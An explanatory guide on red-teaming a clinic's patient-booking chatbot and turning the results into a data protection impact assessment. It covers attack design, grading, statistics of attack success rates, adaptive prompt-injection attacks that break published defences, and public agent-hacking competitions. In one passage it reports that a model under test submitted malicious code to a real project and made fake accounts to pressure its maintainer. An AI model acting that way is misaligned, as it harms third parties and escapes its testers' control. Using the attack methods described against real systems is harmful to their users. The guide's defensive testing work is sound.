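Testing a model before adding safeguards shows what it can do and what someone who defeated the safeguards would get. Ahmad and colleagues note that these early versions are harder to use and that the findings may be out of date by the time the product is finished. Testing the complete system shows what users will encounter, though some protections, such as suspending abusive accounts, may not operate until after release. Testing the live product covers those protections too, but the public is already exposed to its risks by then.

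The clinic has no early version of the model to test. It should attack the exact version it plans to release, with the instructions, the filter and the calendar link in place, and write down the version number. It could then rerun the unsuccessful attacks with its filter switched off. If many of them succeed, only the filter protects patients from those attacks, and the clinic should record that in the DPIA.

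Testers also need access to the chatbot. The ordinary chat window is closest to what patients will use, while a direct software connection lets a program make thousands of attempts. Deciding how much to tell the testers about the defences is harder. A tester who has read the chatbot's instructions and knows how the filter works wastes less time, and a patient attacker could work much of this out anyway. But one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees thought that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative, because they looked for faults where the developers had already looked. With four testers, the clinic could brief two fully and tell the other two nothing about the defences.

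### How long the testers have

Ofcom learned that Google's red-teaming exercises typically last one and a half to three months. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 over the six months before its release. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, for a total of 500 to 2,000 hours. At the reported rate of about $100 an hour, their pay would come to $50,000 to $200,000.

The clinic should plan backwards from the launch. If it expects two weeks of testing, three weeks of repairs and a week to repeat the tests, the testers must start at least six weeks before the first patient uses the chatbot.

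Testers also need enough time for each conversation. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely persist for so long. That may be reasonable if the weakness only lets users coax a chatbot into swearing, but someone with a strong motive, such as a jealous partner, may persist for that long.

### What will count as a failure

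Ofcom, citing the research institute Data & Society, says that a red team is most useful when everyone agrees that its findings are real flaws. Reaching that agreement takes care. If a tester posing as a neighbour asks about Mrs Keller, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss her appointment on Tuesday, one reviewer might record a refusal and another a leak. Under the clinic's definition, "reveals or confirms any detail", the reply is a leak.

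Some testers use a graded scale instead of pass or fail. The safety company ActiveFence distinguishes a clear refusal from a reply that is harmless only because the model did not understand the request. This is useful because a later, more capable model might understand the same request and comply.

The clinic also needs a threshold for each harm, usually expressed as a maximum attack success rate. It might accept a few clumsy answers in a hundred about opening hours, but delay the release if a tester obtains another patient's appointment details even once. It should set these thresholds before testing, when nobody knows which ones will delay the launch.

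### Who does the testing

**Employees or outsiders.** Employees can start early, already know the product, and can test it without the company having to share trade secrets with outsiders. Outsiders have less to lose by reporting bad news and may have expertise that the company lacks. OpenAI used both, with employees testing first to find the areas where outside experts should concentrate. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers see new models before their competitors do, which may give them an advantage in research or business.

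A company can also pay outsiders for each weakness they find. Snap, whose DPIAs for My AI the ICO examined, did this for its generative AI features with the security firm HackerOne. Snap started with about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibited. One of its safety staff said that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Bounties are a good way to find weaknesses but are less useful for measuring how often a defence works, because failed attacks earn no reward.

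**Experts or the public.** A pharmacist can spot a dangerous dose that a software tester would miss, but experts do not always know how people behave with a chatbot. Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose therapy chatbot team had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' standard clinical questionnaires left some users confused or impatient when a chatbot asked the questions.

Public events bring in people with more varied experience. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and took part in three such events. They found that the events helped teach people how generative AI fails, but that companies invited the public only to test finished systems, not to help decide what to build. The clinic could avoid part of this problem by showing a few patients an early design, while it can still drop features they dislike, and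 inviting them back to attack the working version.

Human testers can change course when an attack looks promising, but they are slow. Anthropic needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks from 324 paid participants, about 120 each. A program can produce that many variants far more quickly, but it may not identify which ones matter, particularly in languages other than English. When ActiveFence tested models for hate speech in Bengali, it relied on native speakers who knew the phrases that nationalists in Bangladesh used against Hindus.

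Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the clinic should try current tools before accepting those criticisms. It makes sense to combine manual and automated testing. People find a weakness, a program generates variations on it and rates the results, and people check a sample of the ratings. OpenAI did something similar with its image generator DALL-E 3, basing automated tests on testers' attacks that it could rerun on later versions.

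### What the EU code asks of evaluators

The most detailed official expectations are in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which applies to signatories whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

- **Independence:** Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own. They may do without outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe in the relevant respect, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They must not store or analyse the outsiders' test data without permission.
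- **Skills:** A team needs both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk in question. The code's examples include a doctorate, equivalent research or engineering experience, and three years of work in a relevant field.
- **Access:** Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's reasoning and internal calculations. They should also receive information such as its instructions and earlier test results.
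- **Time:** The code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most risks and methods.

The provider still chooses its outside evaluators, who may want to be invited back. The rule on test data gives the evaluators some protection, because a provider that could watch the attacks as they happened could prepare the model for those attacks.

None of this binds the clinic, but it can use the same headings when it hires a testing firm. It might ask who on the firm's team has worked in healthcare, and insist that the firm report to both the data protection officer and the manager in charge of the launch.

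### Pressure from inside the organisation

A well-designed test can still fail if the organisation does not want to hear the results. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described red teaming that began only once the software was complete, and four described testing just before release. By then, any serious finding means expensive changes and a missed deadline. One tester remembered his boss hinting on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to save trouble later.

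Another tester worked on a weather forecasting system. His team fabricated disaster warnings and found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI. The company's leaders at first thought the fake warnings might make good publicity, but later ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

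These accounts come from a small group of people working in China, whom the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The study does not include their managers' accounts and cannot show how common such pressure is. But the testers attribute the pressure to a fixed launch date and testing that comes last, which could happen at any company. The clinic can reduce the pressure by testing parts of the chatbot as they become ready and by naming someone outside the project who can postpone the launch.

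### When the test itself is illegal

The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, is a crime in the UK. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such an image may therefore commit an offence, and Ofcom warns that even an attempt can be criminal. Writing for the government, Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

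Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised people who test whether a tool can produce prohibited material, or whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. The defences can also cover testing for extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and guides to abusing children. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers.

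This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it does not make any testing lawful by itself. The Secretary of State must make regulations that create the defence and then authorise the particular tester, possibly with conditions. Until both steps are complete, a company that generates this material as a test has no protection under section 111. Before running such a test, a company should have a lawyer check whether regulations exist and whether its authorisation covers the test. Testing is also optional under the scheme, and some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

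Ofcom describes an indirect method from Thorn, a child safety organisation. Testers check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, they assume it could combine them. That result is a sensible warning sign, but the method cannot show whether a filter would block the combination, which is what the company most needs to know. Providers in the EU face a similar difficulty now that the AI Act bans image generators without reasonable safeguards against child sexual abuse material. Before testing, they too should take legal advice in every country where their testers work.

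### Protecting the testers

Tests that are lawful can still be distressing. Anthropic found that reading the attacks in its collection could cause offence and anxiety, even without the model's replies. Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. At one company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to resign.

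Ofcom and Ahmad et al. describe several ways to protect testers, including informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Snap and HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to reveal them. Classifiers, which sort content automatically, can reduce how much people have to see, but someone has to label disturbing examples to train them. Shorter shifts help accuracy as well as welfare, since one of Ofcom's interviewees reported that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content.

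The clinic's testers will mostly read about appointments, but some will play patients who are suicidal or afraid of a partner. The clinic should tell them this beforehand and let anyone decline those roles without giving a reason.

### Containing the test

A red team tries to make a system misbehave, so it should plan for what happens if it succeeds. If the clinic's testers attacked the live calendar, they could cancel a real patient's chemotherapy. They should use a copy of the calendar filled with fictitious patients, and send its text messages only to test phones. The copy needs the same access rules, or the results will not apply to the live calendar.

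Containment becomes more important when a system can act on the internet. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted.

The clinic can block every outside connection the test does not need, log what the chatbot does, and give one person the authority and the means to shut it down. It should also get the developer's written permission for the test. Ofcom notes that some developers prohibit outsiders from red-teaming their models and may suspend the accounts of those who try. A suspension could leave the clinic without its chatbot in the middle of a test.

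A successful attack remains dangerous after the test, because anyone who reads the record can repeat it. The clinic should store working attacks where only the people fixing the flaws can see them, and agree on a date for any outside testers to delete their copies.

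## Running the red team and interpreting its numbers

The clinic's four testers now have a chatbot to attack, a calendar of fictitious patients and a written definition of each failure. Over two weeks they will produce thousands of conversations, which the clinic must reduce to a few percentages for its DPIA. The number of tries the testers allow themselves and the way they grade the replies can change those percentages enough to make the same chatbot look either resistant to attack or easy to break.

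### From an attempt to a finding

The testers work in a cycle:

1. A tester attempts an attack, for example by posing as Mrs Keller and asking when her next appointment is.
2. The tester records the whole conversation, the chatbot's version and settings, what the calendar tool returned and whether the filter blocked anything.
3. A colleague who did not write the attack grades the reply against the clinic's definition of a failure.
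4. If the attack worked, the tester tries to reproduce it by sending the same messages in 20 fresh conversations.
5. The tester varies one thing at a time, such as the wording, the language or the patient, and starts again.

Testers need to repeat a successful attack because a model can answer the same message differently each time. An attack that works in 7 of 20 conversations is a repeatable weakness. One that never works again still counts as a failure, since a rare fault has many chances to recur in 500,000 conversations a month. Varying the attack helps testers locate the cause. If the chatbot reveals an appointment only when the tester misspells the patient's name, the fault is probably in the calendar's search.

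An overall rate can hide where the failures are. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run experiments on hijacking AI agents (systems that take actions as well as generate text), and NIST suggests analysing results task by task as well as in total. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 2 per cent. If all 20 are among the 100 attempts to cancel someone else's booking, the safeguard against that one action fails 20 per cent of the time.

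### Comparing two success rates

The clinic's attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but researchers use the same name for other fractions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published rates usually count goals, so a harmful request is one success if any attempt at it worked. Two rates are comparable only if the attacks, the number of attempts and the grading match. Chouldechova and colleagues found mismatches of all three kinds in well-known research.

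One study reported that its method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, against 31 per cent for an established method. The new method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the established one had only one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 undisguised harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent, with a somewhat different grader. Much of that method's apparent success may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

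Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model that gave a helpful answer would look unsafe. Of ten requests about politics, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

Grading errors can make two systems with the same failure rate look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. For the first, the grader catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of good replies. For the second, it catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of good replies.

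If the clinic's developer reports a rate of 0.5 per cent and the clinic measures 3 per cent, both may be right. The developer probably attacked the model without connecting it to a calendar, and used different attacks and another grader. The clinic can fairly compare two versions of its own chatbot if it keeps everything else the same.

### No failures in 1,000 attempts

Suppose the testers make 1,000 attempts to obtain another patient's appointment details and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.3 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher, so 0.3 per cent is the upper limit on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit.

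If 1 per cent of the clinic's 500,000 monthly conversations are attempts of this kind, the upper limit is:

500,000 × 1% × 0.3% = 15 failures a month

The real number may well be zero. Fifteen is roughly the most that the test leaves plausible, and even this depends on several assumptions:

- The clinic has guessed the 1 per cent, and can only check it against real conversations.
- Real attackers are no better than the testers.
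- The attempts are independent. If the testers wrote 10 attacks and reworded each one 100 times, they may really have tested only 10 things, and the upper limit after 10 clean attempts is 26 per cent.
- The graders missed nothing, and the chatbot has not changed since the test.

The clinic would need 15,000 attempts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure a month. A program could run that many, but they would add little if most were rewordings of the same few ideas. For a leak this serious, the clinic gains more from a safeguard that does not depend on the model, such as the code it sends to the patient's phone.

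### One try and a hundred

A prankster who wants to cancel a stranger's booking will not stop after one refusal. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

This assumes that every try has the same chance and that no try affects the next. In practice some messages work far better than others. The same 1 per cent average can then give very different results for someone who keeps repeating one message:

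| How the 1% average arises | Messages that work within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every message works 1% of the time | 63% |
| One message in 10 works 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One message in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% |

A prankster who picks a new message at random each time is back at 63 per cent in all three cases. One who learns from each refusal may do better.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve. They make a limited number of tries at each harmful request, *n*, and estimate from the results a number α that describes how many requests almost never work. The predicted share of requests that succeed within a larger number of tries, *N*, is:

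1 − (1 − share within *n* tries) × (*n* / *N*)^α

If 74 per cent of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 90 per cent should succeed within 1,000. In the paper's experiments, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

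When the US government's testers repeated their hijacking attacks on agents, the average success rate also rose, from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The clinic should therefore report the success rate for a single try and for repeated tries, and state how many tries the attacker gets.

### When software grades the replies

The clinic also wants to know how often its chatbot gives medical advice outside the approved text. The testers collect 10,000 replies, too many to read, so they use an automated grader, which flags 4 per cent. Earlier checks showed that the grader catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good replies.

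*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

(4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2.3%

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 227 | 205 |
| Good replies | 9,773 | 195 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 |

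Almost half the flags are false alarms. The correction assumes that the clinic knows both error rates and that they hold for these replies. A small mistake in the false-alarm rate matters because that rate is close to the share of replies flagged. If the grader wrongly flags 3 per cent of good replies instead of 2, the true rate is 1.1 per cent.

Suppose the clinic estimated the 2 per cent false-alarm rate by checking 200 good replies, of which the grader flagged four. The real rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the corrected failure rate from zero to nearly 4 per cent. Checking 2,000 good replies would narrow the corrected rate to between about 1.5 and 2.9 per cent. It would be quicker for staff to read all 400 flagged replies, plus a sample of the rest to look for failures the grader missed.

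Real graders are often much worse than the clinic's. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four graders on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A model built for grading caught 97 per cent of the harmful replies but also flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless ones. Three general chat models prompted to grade caught 6, 17 and 65 per cent of the harmful replies. Between 39 and 88 per cent of their correct verdicts changed when Gao added a sentence of refusal before the harmful text, which was otherwise unchanged. These were small models and Gao did not refine their instructions, so a current large model may do far better, but the clinic would have to check.

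Nearly half of the replies in Gao's data were harmful, which makes a grader prone to false alarms look more accurate than it would if harmful replies were rare. If the purpose-built grader made errors at the same rates on a chatbot that fails 2 per cent of the time, only about one in nine of the replies it flagged would be harmful.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed 6,642 replies that an automated grader had flagged as harmful and agreed with it in only 22 per cent of cases. Four other graders did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Combining their results did not solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes. The study covered only replies that a grader had already flagged, not the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easier to grade. Still,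 a high attack success rate may partly reflect attacks that confuse the grader. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Corrections can also fail when carried over from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to exam questions and corrected both scores with a single set of grader error rates. In one subject, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The clinic should therefore check its grader again whenever a new version of the chatbot writes noticeably different replies.

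### Attackers who adapt

Even a perfectly graded test measures a system's resistance only to the attacks in the test. Many developers test a defence with a published collection of attacks, which they may also have used to build the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and look for a way round it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack, and they checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

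- Two defences that added instructions to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95 per cent of adaptive ones.
- A model that its developers had trained to resist known injections went from 2 to 96 per cent.
- Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.
- A defence that ran the assistant twice and compared its actions failed 76 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

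The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants together broke every case. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had reported a similar result a few months earlier, with attacks that broke all eight defences it examined.

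These rates don't predict how often the clinic's filter would fail in daily use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and let the program see each filter's confidence score, which a visitor to the clinic's website could not see. They were testing whether a determined attacker could break the defences at all, and they still consider filters useful against casual attacks. The clinic should therefore give testers who know how the filter works time to design attacks against it, and should report their results separately from those of any fixed test.

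Two public competitions on the Gray Swan Arena platform show what many motivated people can do. The UK's AI Security Institute and several major developers supported both competitions, which offered prizes for making AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later one.

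| | Published 2025 | Published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

The results in the last row come from different tasks, so they don't establish a steady trend. In 2025, participants could attack through the chat or through material the agent read. The later competition allowed only instructions hidden in such material, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer to the user.

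Each competition also yields several success rates. In the 2025 competition, an average of 12.7 per cent of user sessions ended in a violation, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation tested. In the later one, participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, of which 8,648 (12.8 per cent) succeeded. Counting every unsubmitted attempt as a failure lowers the rate to 3.2 per cent.

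In one scenario from the 2025 results, a participant got an assistant to fetch and disclose another patient's medical records. Attacks through material the agent read worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks through the chat. The clinic's booking chatbot is therefore less exposed if it reads only what patients type than if it also opens their referral letters.

In the later competition, rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. The competition did not test attacks that build up to their goal over several messages. NIST, which helped analyse the data, values such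 competitions as a source of material for better security tests.

### China's pass mark

The clinic chooses its own thresholds, as do most organisations outside China. The main official pass mark is in a Chinese national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard supports the registration and testing of public generative AI services that can sway opinion.

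| What the test covers | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | People check at least 1,000 answers and software at least 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

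The 90 per cent mark is a requirement in the standard's main text. The question counts and the two refusal marks come from an appendix labelled "for reference". Providers write the questions themselves and should update them at least once a month. The 31 risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and breaches of trade secrets, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The score therefore partly measures how well a service follows the state's rules on political speech.

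With a fixed mark, providers know before they start how much testing is enough, and they cannot lower it after a bad result. Some of the refusal tests require the model to refuse and others require it to answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything, which would be an easy way to do well in an ordinary red team exercise. The monthly updates should keep the question bank from becoming outdated.

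The 90 per cent mark is nevertheless lenient, since a service can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and pass. All failures also count equally. The question bank needs only 20 questions on privacy, and a random sample of half the bank would include about 10 of them. A service could get all of those wrong and still pass easily.

Chance can decide whether a service close to the threshold passes. A service whose answers are acceptable 89 per cent of the time has about a one in six chance of reaching 90 per cent in a sample of 1,000. If its provider could draw five separate samples and submit the best, the chance would be better than even.

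The more basic weakness is that providers write the questions and can train their models on similar ones. The standard itself suggests using a bank of safety questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would withstand an attacker who adapts. In a note to the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the editor also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

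A numerical pass mark works best as a minimum. It can expose a provider that has done almost no testing, and regulators could strengthen it by keeping some test questions secret and setting separate pass marks for the most serious risks.

### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They reviewed published exercises and research and found little agreement on its purpose, what testers should attack, who the testers should be, or what should happen to the results. They accepted that companies might be doing useful work in private, but argued that presenting such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every risk came close to security theater.

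*Security practices in AI development* (2025) applies the charge to AI companies' public statements. It argues that when a company acknowledges a danger and announces that its red team is already dealing with it, the company looks responsible and may influence regulation as a result. The argument is about what companies gain by talking about red teaming, so it could hold even where the testing is good.

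A red team doesn't need a precise number to be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as an "existence proof". One recorded conversation in which the chatbot reveals Mrs Keller's appointment proves that it can happen, whatever the success rate, and the clinic must fix it however red teaming is defined. A clean result doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe, because testing, as Nasr and colleagues write, can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it.

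Others defend the method but criticise how companies use it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as a small part of a larger set of tools and argues that current practice focuses too much on technical flaws in models. Such testing misses flaws outside the model, like the clinic's weak identity check.

Research since 2024 has strengthened both sides of the argument over whether red teaming is theater. The competitions documented tens of thousands of failures, including many in new models from well-funded developers, which makes red teaming hard to dismiss. But the studies of graders and adaptive attacks found that reassuring numbers were often wrong, sometimes by more than 90 percentage points. The charge of theater is therefore strongest against a company that publishes a low attack success rate without saying who attacked, how many times they tried and who graded the replies.

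Outside testers can make such claims easier to check. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public exercises run by third parties and draws on three large ones. One, a US pilot in late 2024, opened its online qualifying round to any adult resident. Another tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages in Asia. But outside testers usually depend on the developer to fix what they find.

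## Acting on the findings and deciding whether to release

The clinic's testers have finished their first round, and the launch is four weeks away. In one part of the test, they asked the chatbot 1,000 everyday questions about symptoms and medicines. In 23 cases, it gave medical advice that no doctor at the clinic had approved. Twenty of these answers were harmless, such as telling someone with a cold to rest. In the other three, the chatbot gave a dose or told a patient to stop taking a drug.

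### From a finding to an entry in the DPIA

The clinic's DPIA already lists the risk that the chatbot invents medical advice. Before the test, the staff guessed this was a reasonable possibility with some impact on patients, because they were imagining tips about colds. That is a medium risk on the matrix in the ICO's guidance. The number of failures now raises the likelihood, and the three dangerous answers raise the severity.

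The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which accompanies its draft form, defines inherent risk as the risk with the originally planned measures in place. The clinic ran its first test with its planned instructions and emergency filter in place, so the result is evidence of inherent risk, while the retest will be evidence of residual risk.

The finding might look like this in the DPIA. The rows for evidence and the retest are additions to the EDPB's form.

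| Field | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A patient acts on medical advice that the chatbot invented |
| Evidence | 23 failures in 1,000 questions, three of them dangerous |
| Likelihood | More likely than not (was: reasonable possibility) |
| Severity | Serious harm (was: some impact) |
| Modulating factors | Patients may be ill, and they trust the clinic |
| Level | High, not acceptable |
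| Additional measure | A filter that blocks replies containing unapproved medical advice |
| Owner and deadline | Head of IT, three weeks |
| Status | Planned |
| Retest | Week four, with old and new questions |

The status should stay at "planned" until the filter exists. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures operating in the live environment, with evidence that they work, so a filter that has only run on the test copy does not qualify.

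A finding is harder to ignore when it has a named owner and a specific measure to address it. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reviewed 79 DPIAs from EU institutions and found one that referred to "possible measures" without identifying any. Some others identified risks but did not address them.

In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of people who carry out such assessments, one participant described four ways to treat a risk: accept it, avoid it, reduce it or share it. Sharing the risk does little for the clinic's patients, because an insurer may agree to pay if a patient sues, but that doesn't prevent the patient from taking the wrong dose.

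### Comparing the measures

The EDPB's form has a column for how effective each measure is, but the explainer gives no figures for it. The clinic has to rely on published research and its own tests.

| Measure | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting data, or deleting it sooner | Nobody can leak or steal what the clinic does not hold; keeping conversations for 30 days instead of 90 shrinks the store by two-thirds | Less evidence for handling complaints and tracing faults |
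| Changing the model | A large improvement in some cases; attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models in Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 competition | Every earlier test has to be repeated |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Fewer accidental failures and casual attacks | Some ordinary requests refused; weak against determined attackers |
| Limiting features or users | Closes off a route to harm, or exposes fewer people to it | A less useful product |
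| Age checks | Stricter settings for children, or no access | More data about every user, and some wrong ages |
| Human review | Catches mistakes that take judgement to recognise | Staff time, delay, and one more person reading the conversation |
| Not releasing | Removes all risk from the product | Patients lose its benefits and keep the faults of the old service |

The best evidence concerns filters and changes to the model. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted to them. But a patient who asks about her tablets in good faith is not trying to get past a filter, so it may protect her well even if it would not stop a jealous partner.

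Changes to training can also reduce what a model memorises. Removing duplicate documents from the training data should help, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Only the developer, or a clinic that fine-tunes its own model, can make these changes.

Limiting features is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. For example, if patients can't upload referral letters, nobody can hide an attack in an uploaded letter.

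Age checks can reduce one risk but create another. Snap infers users' ages, which makes it harder for a child to pass as an adult but also creates more data about each user. A selfie check, like the one FC Barcelona used to confirm identity, would collect even more sensitive data. The clinic already asks for a date of birth, so it can refer children to a receptionist without collecting anything more.

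The time human review takes depends on how much staff have to read. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 500,000 monthly conversations, the clinic needs more than 4,000 staff hours a month. If only 2 per cent of conversations raise a medical question, reviewing those 10,000 takes about 83 hours. Reviewers would also find it hard to stay attentive, because they would see more than 40 acceptable answers for every bad one. Patients who write in the evening would have to wait until morning.

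A decision to hold a product back can be temporary. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* describes a company that paused its plans to train language models on users' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened. The clinic could likewise postpone the chatbot and keep its telephone line. It should find out how often its receptionists give wrong advice before using their mistakes as an argument for the chatbot.

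### The retest

The clinic chooses the filter. Three weeks later, the testers repeat the 1,000 medical questions, along with 1,000 ordinary requests that the chatbot should handle, such as moving an appointment. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved medical advice | 23 in 1,000 (2.3%; range 1.5–3.4%) | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%; range 0.02–0.7%) |
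| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 10 in 1,000 (1%; range 0.5–1.8%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%; range 2.9–5.4%) |

The ranges before and after do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. The range for the two remaining failures is wide compared with the estimate. If the true rate were 0.72 per cent, a test of 1,000 questions would still produce two or fewer failures about one time in 40.

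With 10,000 medical questions a month, unapproved answers would fall from about 230 to about 20, though the second figure could be anywhere from 2 to 72. The chatbot would also wrongly refuse about 15,000 more ordinary requests a month, roughly 70 for each unapproved answer prevented. If every refused patient phones and each call takes four minutes, the 40 branches would need another 1,000 hours of receptionists' time a month, or 25 hours each.

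That may be an acceptable trade-off for preventing dangerous advice, but the average doesn't show which patients are refused. The clinic should read all 40 refusals. If most involve patients who write in a second language or mention a pregnancy, the filter is denying them a service that other patients receive.

The IT staff built the filter after seeing the 23 failures, so it would be surprising if it missed many of them. Repeating the old questions shows whether the repair fixed the known faults, but it gives little evidence of how the filter will handle questions that nobody has asked yet.

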